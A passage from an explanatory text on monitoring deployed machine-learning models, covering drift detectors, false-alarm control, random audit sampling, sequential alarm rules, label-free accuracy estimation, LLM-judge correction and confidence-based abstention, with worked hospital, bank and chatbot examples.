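If nothing has changed, new records resemble old ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a positive result is due to chance, the program pools the records, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result for each split. The method takes a lot of computation because it compares every pair of records, and two samples of 10,000 records each contain about 200 million pairs. Approximations reduce the computation. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) used one on a table with 137.5 million rows at Trendyol, a Turkish e-commerce company, and needed about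 2.7 seconds for each window of 2.75 million rows.

Another way to detect a change is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of the records and tests it on the rest. If it does no better than chance, the analyst has no evidence of a change. If it does better, the analyst can look at the records it most confidently labelled as new, which often show what has changed. At the hospital, these might be records that combine a newborn's blood values with a pensioner's age.

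The hospital can also compare the model's outputs, which it already stores. A KS test or a stability index on the predicted risks requires only one comparison, and a change in a variable that the model hardly uses will not trigger it. But if one input drifts in a way that raises the scores and another in a way that lowers them, the changes can cancel out and the average score may stay the same.

### How many cases a detector needs

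Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these approaches in *Failing Loudly*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2019 and became a standard reference. They used two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and changed the test data in ten ways, such as adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class, or making tiny changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the share of images affected from 10 to 100 percent and the number of images given to each detector from 10 to 10,000. The table shows the share of changes that four of the detectors found.

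| Detector | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the classifier's outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier for old and new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Testing the outputs worked best overall. The researchers ran a KS test on the probability that the image classifier assigned to each class, and corrected for the number of tests. Operators can apply this method to a model they already have. However, its detection rate varied widely with the size of the change and the share of images affected. The test found more than half of the large changes with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to find 54 percent of the small ones. When only a tenth of the images had changed, it needed 1,000 to find 54 percent of the changes. A hospital that scores 50 patients a day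 would take 20 days to collect that many.

Rabanser and colleagues knew that a detected change may be harmless. Their method flagged photographs of objects taken from new angles, though the classifier was as accurate on them as before. It even flagged MNIST's original test set, apparently because its handwritten sixes slant differently from those in the training set.

Recent work has largely confirmed these measurements but has made the problem of harmless drift look more serious. Pullu and colleagues repeated the experiments for three of the methods and got detection rates that differed from the originals by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which Rabanser co-wrote, tested 15 existing detectors on 14 data sets and called a shift harmful if the model's accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. That threshold is debatable, since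 one of the supposedly harmless shifts lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, which many operators would want to know about. MMD raised an alarm every time on five of the seven harmless shifts. The output test that had won in 2019 did better, but it also raised an alarm every time on a set of income data where the model's accuracy had risen by 9.4 points, a shift that would count as harmless under any threshold.

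### Ten false alarms a day

Chance also causes false alarms here, as it did when the hospital split its results into 20 patient groups. Testing 200 variables every day at the 5 percent level produces an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. If the variables are independent, a day without a false alarm will practically never occur.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. A variable then raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.025 percent, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5 percent, or about 18 days a year. The corrected test is less sensitive to real changes. For example, if a yes-or-no variable used to be "yes" in half of all cases, an uncorrected test on 1,000 new cases raises an alarm when that share moves by about 3 percentage points, while a corrected test raises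 one when it moves by about 6.

The correction only reduces alarms that are due to chance. Real changes, such as winter flu or a new ward that alters the mix of patients, can still raise alarms, and a larger sample makes them easier to detect, whether or not they matter. In an extreme case at Trendyol, Pullu and colleagues ran a corrected KS test on each column of the company's table, and it raised an alarm in every window, both before and after the change they had inserted. A few columns that resembled identification numbers caused this, because their values in each window differed from those in the reference sample. An operator can avoid some of these alarms by leaving out such columns, comparing this January with last January, and requiring a minimum size of change as well as a low p-value.

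### When the inputs stay the same

The opposite error is worse, because no alarm sounds. Suppose the bank receives the same mix of applicants two years running, but a recession hits the self-employed:

- Last year: 500 salaried applicants, of whom 2% default, and 500 self-employed applicants, of whom 5% default. Total: 35 defaults.
- This year: 500 salaried applicants, of whom 2% default, and 500 self-employed applicants, of whom 15% default. Total: 85 defaults.

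The stability index is exactly 0, and the model still predicts 35 defaults. This is concept drift, so no test of the inputs or outputs can detect it, however large the sample.

Pullu and colleagues tested this on 20 artificial data streams from five families, designed so that the inputs stayed stable while their relation to the right answer changed. In four of the families, one-variable input tests, including the stability index, detected nothing. They raised alarms in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the data. The researchers gave MMD and three related methods the right answer as an additional column, and these methods detected the change in every family. A bank would not have the right answer until a year later.

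Tests that use the right answers also miss some changes. In the Trendyol table, the researchers created an artificial answer and changed how it depended on the inputs. With strong changes, the approximate version of MMD raised an alarm in 80 percent of the affected windows and 3 percent of the unaffected ones. The 3 percent may be slightly too low, because they set the alarm threshold using some of the same unaffected windows. With weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6 percent of the answers, none of the tests was reliable.

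### Methods that try to flag only harmful drift

Several research groups have looked for ways to raise an alarm without labels, and only when accuracy falls. One approach, which *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) attributes to Amoukou and colleagues, is to train a second model to estimate the first model's errors and watch whether the estimate rises. This presumably works only while the second model's estimates stay accurate on the new data, which an operator can't check without labels.

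Another family of methods relies on disagreement between models. Detectron, by Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), trains additional classifiers to agree with the original model on old data and disagree with it on new data. Doing both is hard when the new cases resemble the old ones, so if it is easy, the old data provide little guidance on the new cases, and the model's answers to them may be wrong. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) recommends Detectron for samples of fewer than 100 cases and states that it assumes the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. That assumption fails for the self-employed borrowers in the example above.

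Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea to tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, which make predictions for a new table without being trained on it first. Their method, CALD, works as follows:

1. The operator sets aside some labelled cases from the original data as an anchor.
2. When a new batch arrives, the program stores the model's predictions for it.
3. The program briefly retrains the model's final layers with two aims, to answer the anchor cases correctly and to contradict the stored predictions.
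4. If the batch resembles the original data, the two aims conflict and the error on the anchor stays high. If the batch is different, they interfere less and the error falls.
5. The program does the same with 50 batches known to come from the original data, and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor error is lower than about 95 percent of theirs.

With 50 such comparison batches, the chance of a false alarm on unchanged data is at most about 7 percent, provided that the operator fixes all the settings in advance. The researchers did not do this for their main results. They chose one setting, the learning rate, partly by looking at data that they knew had shifted, although they report similar average results with a fixed rate. Averaging their results over the seven harmful and the seven harmless shifts gives:

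| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Test on the model's outputs | 88% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |

With TabICL, CALD is better than the older methods on both counts, but it still raises an alarm on more than four in ten harmless shifts. With TabPFN, it is no better than the simple output test. The researchers explain that no method of this kind can be perfect, because a shift reduces accuracy only if it brings in more of the cases that the model gets wrong, and without labels nobody knows exactly which cases those are. Their mathematical proof that CALD separates harmful shifts from unchanged data covers only extreme shifts, and none of the ten data sets they checked met the proof's condition. They also exclude engineering errors and changes in how inputs relate to answers, so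 a hospital using CALD would still need someone to notice that the scales had switched to pounds.

Monitoring can also focus on cases where errors do the most damage. *DriftGuard* (2026), a monitor for models that filter toxic comments, combines a measure of overall drift with separate signals for harmful content and for the model's risk of error. The extra signals help moderators decide which alarms to check first, though they don't make the drift test more accurate.

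### Chest X-rays at two hospital trusts

Few studies have tried such monitoring where people would use it. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) installed a monitoring platform at two trusts of Britain's National Health Service. The platform belongs to Newton's Tree, which employs some of the researchers. The researchers ran stored chest X-rays, 898 at one site and 564 at the other, through two commercial AI products as if the images were arriving in daily practice. The images stayed at each hospital, and only summary figures left. Results appeared on the dashboard an average of 20 seconds after an image came in.

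The platform first looked for unusual images by reducing each X-ray to 27 numbers and flagging those far from the average. It flagged 78 of the 898 images at the first site. The researchers report that 90 percent of these had real quality problems, such as a badly positioned patient, although their breakdown covers only 66 images. The number 78 means little, because they had set the threshold to flag slightly under 10 percent of almost any collection. The check also compared each image with the rest of its collection, so it could find odd images but not a gradual change affecting all of them.

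To monitor the products' outputs, the researchers used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for each finding, such as a mass or an enlarged vessel. The chart keeps a running score of how often the product reports the finding compared with the rate expected from the patients' age and sex, and it signals when the evidence favours a doubling or a halving of the odds. Four charts signalled, three for one product and one for the other, although neither vendor had updated its model. The researchers had set each chart's false-alarm rate at 5 percent and did not correct for the number of charts. If each product reported 20 findings, checking both directions would take 80 charts, and on average four would signal by chance. The researchers acknowledge that some of the signals may be due to chance.

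The researchers also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's findings, with four readers at each site. Acceptance stayed level at the first site, but at the second the fitted rate rose from about 70 to about 83 percent over ten sessions. Those readers may have stopped checking the findings, or they may have learned when the product is right, and the researchers could not tell which without labels.

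The study simulated the deployment but did not simulate failures such as a replaced scanner, a corrupted feed or an altered model, so it did not measure the sensitivity of any of the platform's checks. It does show that hospitals can run such a platform. However, the platform deleted its raw monitoring data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted the data from the second site, so they could analyse inputs and outputs only at the first.

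Evidence that monitoring tools work is usually thin. In their 2026 review, Naveed and colleagues examined 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. The review also found that tools now automate much of the work of detecting problems, but people still do most of the configuration, investigation of alarms and decisions about how to respond. An operator who buys a drift monitor will therefore probably get a working alarm, but little evidence of how often its alarms will be justified.

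## Estimating the error rate from a checked sample

An operator has to compare some of the system's outputs with the right answers to find out whether an alarm is justified. Checking every output would usually take as much effort as doing the work without the system, so operators check a sample. If the sample is badly chosen, the estimated error rate can be misleading however large the sample is.

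In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) discuss letting AI report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. British rules currently forbid this because a human has to sign off each report, though one product, from the company Oxipit, already has European approval for it. Hospitals normally find reading errors through discrepancy audits, which follow up disagreements between readings. If no radiologist reads the normal images, these audits have no disagreements to follow up. Nash and colleagues therefore suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI classed as normal. They doubt that incident reports could find these errors instead, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

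### Why the sample has to be random

In a random sample, every case has a known chance of selection that doesn't depend on whether the output was right. The sample's error rate therefore matches the true rate on average, whatever the model is and whatever has changed around it. This isn't true of a sample of complaints, because some errors go unnoticed. For example, a patient whose X-ray was reported as normal despite a small tumour has no reason to complain until symptoms appear.

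Software should pick the cases when the AI produces its output, before anyone knows how they turned out. The radiologist should also not know what the AI concluded, since people tend to agree with an answer they have already seen. A hospital could do this by mixing the sampled images into the ordinary worklist. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists who read only abnormal images may gradually lose their sense of what a normal one looks like, and that a random supply of normal images could also prevent this.

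Re-reading measures the share of "normal" reports that are wrong, not the share of abnormal X-rays that the AI misses. Suppose a hospital takes 10,000 X-rays, 3,000 of them abnormal, and the AI reports 4,000 as normal. If 0.5 percent of those 4,000 are actually abnormal, the AI has missed 20 of the 3,000 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.3 percent. To calculate sensitivity, the hospital also needs to estimate the total number of abnormal X-rays, which it does using the images that radiologists still read.

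The radiologist's reading is also imperfect. Nash and colleagues point out that there is no standard definition of a normal chest X-ray, and that what is normal for an old patient with lung disease may not be normal for a young one. If the readers miss one abnormality in five, the audit's error rate will be a fifth too low. Having a second reader check some of the sample would show how large this problem is.

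### No errors in 300 cases

Suppose radiologists re-read 300 of the "normal" X-rays and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero. If it is *p*, the probability of 300 correct reports in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If the hospital above finds no errors in 300 re-reads, the upper bound on its error rate is about 1 percent. A common shortcut for estimating the bound when no errors are found is to divide 3 by the number of cases. An error rate of 1 percent would mean 40 missed patients and a sensitivity of 98.7 percent. Nash and colleagues cite studies that report sensitivities above 99 percent, and confirming that would take about 400 clean re-reads rather than 300. If the true error rate is 0.5 percent, the hospital still has a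 22 percent chance of finding no errors in 300 cases. A single error would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 percent.

### Checking doubtful cases more often

A simple random sample gives every case the same chance of being checked, so it can include very few cases from a small but important group, such as smokers with a cough and weight loss. In a stratified sample, the operator divides the cases into groups and draws randomly from each, so that every group gets enough checks.

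The operator can also check doubtful cases more often and undo the imbalance afterwards. Each checked case then counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Suppose a model handles 10,000 cases and is unsure about 1,000 of them:

| Group | Cases | Checked | Errors found | Each error counts as | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Confident | 9,000 | 300 | 3 | 30 | 90 |

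The estimated error rate is 190 out of 10,000, or 1.9 percent. Someone who forgot the weights would divide 23 errors by 500 checks and report 4.6 percent.

The gain in precision for the overall rate is modest, with a standard error of 0.56 points compared with 0.61 for a simple random sample of 500. The main benefit is that the operator has 200 checks of doubtful cases instead of about 50. The drawback is that each error found in the confident group now moves the overall estimate by 0.3 points. If the operator stopped checking confident cases altogether, weighting could not correct for their absence, and the audit would miss the errors the model made with high confidence.

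### How long it takes to notice a rise

Now suppose the operator knows from long experience that 5 percent of outputs are wrong, and wants to notice if this rises to 8 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of catching the rise, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The required number of checked cases is

*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.08 × 0.92)) / (0.08 − 0.05)]² ≈ 383

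Here 1.645 is the number of standard errors that chance exceeds 5 percent of the time, and 0.842 is the corresponding figure for 20 percent. With 383 cases, the operator would expect 19 errors at the old rate and 31 at the new one, and would raise an alarm at 27. Smaller rises take far more checking:

| Rise | Cases to check | At 200 a week | At 50 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 150 | 1 week | 3 weeks |
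| 5% to 8% | 383 | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 5% to 6% | 3,118 | 16 weeks | 63 weeks |

If a radiologist needs two minutes per image, 200 re-reads a week take almost seven hours and 50 take under two. The operator has to weigh saving five hours a week against six more weeks of extra errors. The label delay adds to the detection time, and the calculation treats the old rate of 5 percent as exact. If that rate is an estimate, as when comparing two versions of a model, the operator needs more cases.

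### Why looking every week breaks an ordinary test

The 5 percent chance of a false alarm applies only if the operator tests once, after 383 cases. An operator with a dashboard will look every week and react to the first bad result. If it runs a separate test on each week's new cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93 percent. If it instead tests all the cases collected so far, the chance grows more slowly because the weekly results overlap, but it still reaches about 17 percent after ten tests and keeps growing.

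Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, used simulated data to show that repeated checks can make a statistical bound unreliable. They computed an ordinary lower bound for an average at up to 100 points as the data came in. The bound was designed to be wrong at most 10 percent of the time. It stayed within that limit when they checked once, but its error rate quickly exceeded 10 percent when they checked repeatedly. The Bonferroni correction fixes this but makes the test weaker than necessary, because it ignores the overlap in data between checks.

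A sequential test is designed for any number of looks at the results. It is easiest to understand as a bet against the claim that the error rate is still 5 percent. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 (0.08/0.05) for each wrong output and by 0.968 (0.92/0.95) for each right one. At an error rate of 5 percent, the average factor is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet *ever* multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore check the stake after every case and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent however long the system runs.

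If the error rate rises to 8 percent, the stake reaches 20 and triggers the alarm after about 370 cases on average, close to the 383 that the ordinary test requires, though an unlucky run can take much longer. If the rate jumps to 15 percent, the alarm comes after about 70 cases, while an operator using the ordinary test would still wait for all 383.

### The alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas

In practice, the operator knows neither the original error rate nor the new one exactly, and the rate may keep changing. The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas handles both problems. They call the expected loss the risk. If every error counts as 1, the risk is simply the error rate. The test works like this:

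1. The operator chooses a tolerance ε, such as 5 points, so that small changes don't raise alarms.
2. The null hypothesis is that the running risk, meaning the average risk over all cases since launch, never exceeds the original risk plus ε.
3. From labelled data collected before launch, a program calculates an upper bound *U* on the original risk.
4. As new labels arrive, the program calculates a lower bound *L* on the running risk. This bound is valid at all times at once, with a fixed probability such as 97.5 percent.
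5. The operator raises an alarm as soon as *L* > *U* + ε.

A false alarm can happen only if at least one of the bounds is wrong. If each has a 2.5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5 percent. One way to get the lower bound is to run a bet like the one above against every possible error rate and take the lowest rate that the bets have not yet ruled out. This method requires the error rate to stay constant after launch. Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound for a rate that drifts, which tracks the average error rate.

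The test doesn't depend on the kind of drift, but it needs labels, which may arrive late, and many of them must come from before launch. In one simulation with 1,000 labeled cases from before launch, *U* was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound had to rise 7.5 points above that measured rate to trigger the alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried the method on distorted images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, set the tolerance at 10 points and fed the network batches of 50 images. Of the distortions they tested, only shifting the digit within the frame consistently raised alarms, although it looks the least harmful to a person. In a second experiment, a model gave a set of possible answers for each photograph, and the test tracked how often the set contained the right one. Only the thickest of three levels of artificial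 fog consistently raised an alarm. The method separated harmless changes from harmful ones, which the drift detectors in the previous section often failed to do, but only because it had the labels.

The running risk is slow to show a rise in errors because it includes all the earlier good months. Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 percent for a year and then jumps to 15 percent. If the alarm line is 8 percent, the average since launch will not cross it for another 22 weeks, even if the operator knows the error rate exactly. The operator can avoid this by starting a new test every week and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This changes the guarantee, because a false alarm will come sooner or later, though with a 1 percent limit for each test, false alarms come at least 100 weeks apart on average. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops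 another method, which detects larger rises in error sooner.

### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

According to *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, hospitals monitor radiology products after the fact, using labels that radiologists laboriously produce by hand. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate accuracy from a system's outputs alone.

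The simplest method is to average the model's confidence in its answers. If the average is 90 percent, the operator estimates that 90 percent of the answers are right. According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), this should work provided that the model is well calibrated and the data has not shifted.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) introduced average thresholded confidence (ATC), which relies less on the exact confidence values. The operator takes old cases with known answers and sets a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy on them. If the model was right on 90 percent of the old cases, 90 percent of them lie above the threshold. If only 80 percent of the new cases do, the estimated accuracy is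 80 percent. In the paper's experiments, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

Both methods fail when the model's calibration has failed. Suppose a model handles 1,000 cases:

| Cases | Average confidence | Accuracy before | Accuracy now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clear ones | 95% | 95% | 80% |
| 500 doubtful ones | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| All | 90% | 90% | 75% |

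1. Before the change, confidence and accuracy agree, and the operator sets the ATC threshold so that 900 of the 1,000 cases exceed it.
2. Concept drift then lowers the accuracy, but the inputs stay the same, and so do the model's answers and its confidence.
3. Average confidence is still 90 percent, and 900 cases still exceed the threshold.
4. Both methods estimate 100 errors, but there are 250.

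The model was already well calibrated on the old labels, so recalibrating it on them wouldn't help. The operator needs new labels. Needing new labels is a serious limitation in medicine, where calibration declined in all four deployed systems that Kopanitsa followed.

Garg and colleagues proved that no method can estimate the error rate from unlabelled data without an assumption about what changed, because different changes can produce the same unlabelled data but different error rates. Suppose an AI classes X-rays with a shadow as abnormal and all others as normal. Among 1,000 patients, 100 are sick, and 80 of them have a shadow, as do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The AI makes 110 errors, missing 20 sick patients and classing 90 healthy ones as abnormal. In the next 1,000 patients, the number of shadows doubles from 170 to 340. If patients with and without a shadow are each as likely to be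 sick as before, the AI makes about 196 errors. If more patients are sick, but sick and healthy patients are each as likely to have a shadow as before, it makes about 134. The hospital cannot tell from the X-rays alone which of these happened.

### Newer tests of estimates without labels

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared several methods of estimating a model's accuracy under 197 shifts. Most were artificial distortions of small photographs, and others were skin images from other institutions. On average, ATC's estimate was 4.4 points away from the true accuracy, and an estimate based on recalibrated average confidence was 7.3 points away. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts confidence separately for each class, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident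 about rare ones. This adjustment reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points.

Sensitivity was harder to estimate than accuracy. The existing methods were off by about 20 points on average, and class-by-class adjustment only reduced this to 15. Such an estimate is of little use to a clinic that wants to know how many melanomas its software misses. The estimates were also poor when the mix of classes changed. On a test set with only the two rarest classes, the estimated accuracy was off by 27 points, or 22 with the adjustment. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also warns that average confidence can overestimate performance, and that both average confidence and ATC assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same.

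Other unlabelled signals also work for some kinds of harm and not for others. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, ran them through two public models, and tried to predict without labels how much each alteration hurt performance. For the Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, predictions based on the shift in the average predicted probability had less than half the error of guessing the average damage from other kinds of alteration. But for the loss of AUROC, the same signal was 63 percent worse than the guess. The good result for the Brier score is partly unsurprising, since the signal and the score both use the predicted probabilities.

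Badea and colleagues also trained a second model to predict the first one's errors, an approach mentioned in the previous section. It explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation in error between images. They don't count this against the approach, because their training set was small and the resulting error model was weak, but an operator with few labels could run into the same difficulty. The study is also limited because its alterations were artificial and both chest X-ray models fell short of its own quality standard.

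### Combining a few labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a model's cheap labels without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, and its confidence intervals need no assumption about the quality of the cheap labels. The estimate is

error rate = average cheap label + average of (human label − cheap label)

where the program takes the first average over many unchecked cases and the second over a small random sample that people have checked.

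Suppose a phone company wants to know how often its chatbot gives wrong answers. A second language model, the judge, marks 12 percent of 10,000 answers as wrong. Staff check another 400 random answers from the same month and find 36 wrong, or 9 percent. The judge marks 52 of these 400 as wrong, or 13 percent, so it overcounts by 4 percentage points. Subtracting 4 points from the original 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 8 percent.

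Without the correction, the company would have reported 12 percent. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises most existing evaluations for treating the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjusting them only by rules of thumb. Judges make systematic errors (for example, the order of the answers can affect their verdicts), and checking more answers with the same judge doesn't remove these errors.

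How much human work the judge saves depends on how often it agrees with people. If it disagrees with the staff on 24 of the 400 answers, the standard error is 1.25 points, compared with 1.43 for the human checks alone. The company would need about 520 human checks to get the same precision without the judge. It can do better by giving the cheap labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula with a weight λ, by which the program multiplies every cheap label:

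error rate = λ × average cheap label + average of (human label − λ × cheap label)

The estimate is correct on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge. In the example, the best value is about 0.58, which lowers the standard error to about 1 point, roughly what 780 human checks alone would give. The company should choose λ from earlier months' data so that this month's results don't influence it. The method also requires the 400 answers to be a random sample. If staff check only answers that customers complained about, the correction will be wrong.

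Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combined this method with the alarm rule of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, their monitor received one case with a true label and 15 without. The table shows when the error rate crossed the permitted line and when each monitor raised an alarm:

| Task | Line crossed | Combined monitor | True labels only |
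|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification with growing noise | Step 600 | Step 760 | Step 800 |
| Language model answering harder questions | Step 280 | Step 500 | Step 530 |

In the image experiment, a monitor that used no true labels raised no alarm. The combined monitor saved 30 to 40 steps and as many human labels, a modest gain. A better judge saved more. With a fixed weight, the alarm on the language model came at about step 528 with the weakest judge and about step 461 with the strongest. The researchers set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 25 percent by default, and an operator who wanted 5 percent would have to wait longer for an alarm.

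### Labels that the system itself distorts

All these methods assume that the label is right. But successful treatment can make a correct alert from the hospital's risk score look false. Suppose the score raises 100 alerts in a month, and 60 of those patients would go to intensive care if nobody intervened. The ward staff treat them early, and only 30 go. The monthly report will show that 30 percent of the alerts were correct, when the true figure is 60 percent. If the staff prevented 50 transfers instead of 30, the reported figure would fall to 10 percent. If the hospital retrained the model on these labels, the model would learn to underestimate the risk to such patients.

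If the hospital also counted early treatment as an event, it would be measuring whether the score predicts what doctors do, which was the original problem with the Epic Sepsis Model. Kopanitsa notes that current reporting guidelines for clinical AI offer little help with labels that the model's use has influenced.

A bank that uses a model to approve loans never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants in a month and 4 percent of those 700 default. The bank can't tell from that rate how many of the other 300 would have defaulted. If the refused group becomes more creditworthy over the years, the model will keep refusing good customers, and none of the bank's own figures will get worse.

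### Remedies and their ethical limits

The most reliable remedy is to exempt a few randomly chosen cases from the system's decisions. The bank could approve 5 percent of the applicants it would normally refuse, or 15 a month. After a year it would have 180 such loans, each representing 20 refusals. If 27 of them default, the bank can estimate that about 15 percent of refused applicants would default, give or take 5 points. But those 27 people would have a debt they couldn't repay and a mark on their credit record, and the bank had reason to expect this. It could limit the harm by offering small loans and excluding the riskiest applicants, though the estimate would then not apply to the people it excluded.

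In a hospital, the equivalent would be to hide the alerts for a random sample of patients. This is easiest to justify while doctors don't know whether the alerts help, if patients still get normal care and an ethics committee has approved the plan. A hospital that can't introduce a new system everywhere at once can also choose at random which wards get it first. The wards still waiting provide labels undistorted by the alerts, and they lose nothing they would otherwise have had.

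Re-reading chest X-rays raises fewer of these concerns, because the randomly selected patients get an extra examination instead of losing one. But radiologists must read the images soon enough for the hospital to call back a patient with a missed tumour. If they read them in a yearly batch, the audit will produce a good estimate of the error rate but may find the tumour too late to help the patient.

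Delaying the action is another option. A bank that suspects fraud can hold a payment for an hour and ask the customer, instead of blocking it and never learning whether it was genuine. Honest customers then wait an hour, which may matter a great deal to someone paying a deposit on a flat. A hospital can run a new model silently before launch, as Mass General Brigham did with Epic's second version. That works only until the silent period ends. Once staff rely on the alerts, delaying them could harm patients.

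Operators can also look for labels outside their own organisation. A credit bureau may know whether a refused applicant repaid a loan from another lender, and a cancer registry may show which patients with "normal" X-rays later had lung cancer. Nobody has to take an extra risk, but the operator is using people's financial or medical records for a purpose they may not have agreed to. The labels are also incomplete, because applicants whom every lender refused don't appear in the data. For those who did get a loan, the other lender chose its own customers and may have charged a different interest rate.

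## Getting a model to signal doubt or decline to answer

An operator can use a random sample to estimate how many outputs are wrong, but not to identify which of today's outputs to distrust. Many models can help because they produce a measure of doubt with each answer. The operator sets a threshold, and when the doubt exceeds it, the system declines to answer (or "abstains") and passes the case to a person or to a simpler fallback, such as a standard form. People can then catch errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

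*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should refuse a case, given the harm an error or a refusal would do. The usual confidence score for a classifier is the highest probability it assigns to any answer. For example, *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses this score to decide which cervical screening samples the model should leave to someone else.

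### The curve of errors against answers

Suppose a phone company's chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day and gets 100 wrong if it answers them all. The company tries four thresholds:

| Minimum confidence | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 100 |
| 85% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 200 |
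| 95% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 500 |

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against the share of questions answered, for every possible threshold. With a useful confidence score, the error rate falls as the chatbot answers fewer questions. It stays at 10 percent if the score is useless, because the chatbot then withholds the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

The company can pick a point on the curve by comparing the cost of staff replies with the cost of wrong answers. The first 100 questions passed to staff prevent 40 errors, the next 100 prevent 20, and the next 300 prevent 30. That is 2.5, 5 and 10 staff replies per error prevented. If a staff reply costs £3 and a wrong answer costs £20, the second step is worth taking because it costs £15 per error prevented, but the third isn't because it costs £30. In general, the model should decline when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds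 the cost of a staff reply divided by the cost of a wrong answer. Here that is 3/20, or 15 percent, which corresponds to the 85 percent threshold in the table. The rule assumes that the model's confidence is well calibrated and that staff answer correctly.

A company that can't put a price on errors can set a maximum error rate and have the model answer as many questions as that allows. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) does this for software that identifies molecules and includes a margin for chance. Alternatively, the company can set the share of cases the model must answer based on how many staff it has, an approach that *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls bounded abstention. Either way, the company needs enough labelled cases. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) warns against interpreting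 error rates based on fewer than 50 answered cases.

Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, where lower is better. But an operator works at only one point, so the error rate at that point matters more. Some language models learn in training when to decline, which gives a single point instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares such models with threshold methods at the same share of questions answered, since a model could otherwise look better just by answering fewer.

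Some errors remain at any threshold. At 85 percent, the chatbot still gives 40 wrong answers a day with high confidence, and only a random check of the answered questions will find them.

### Conformal prediction

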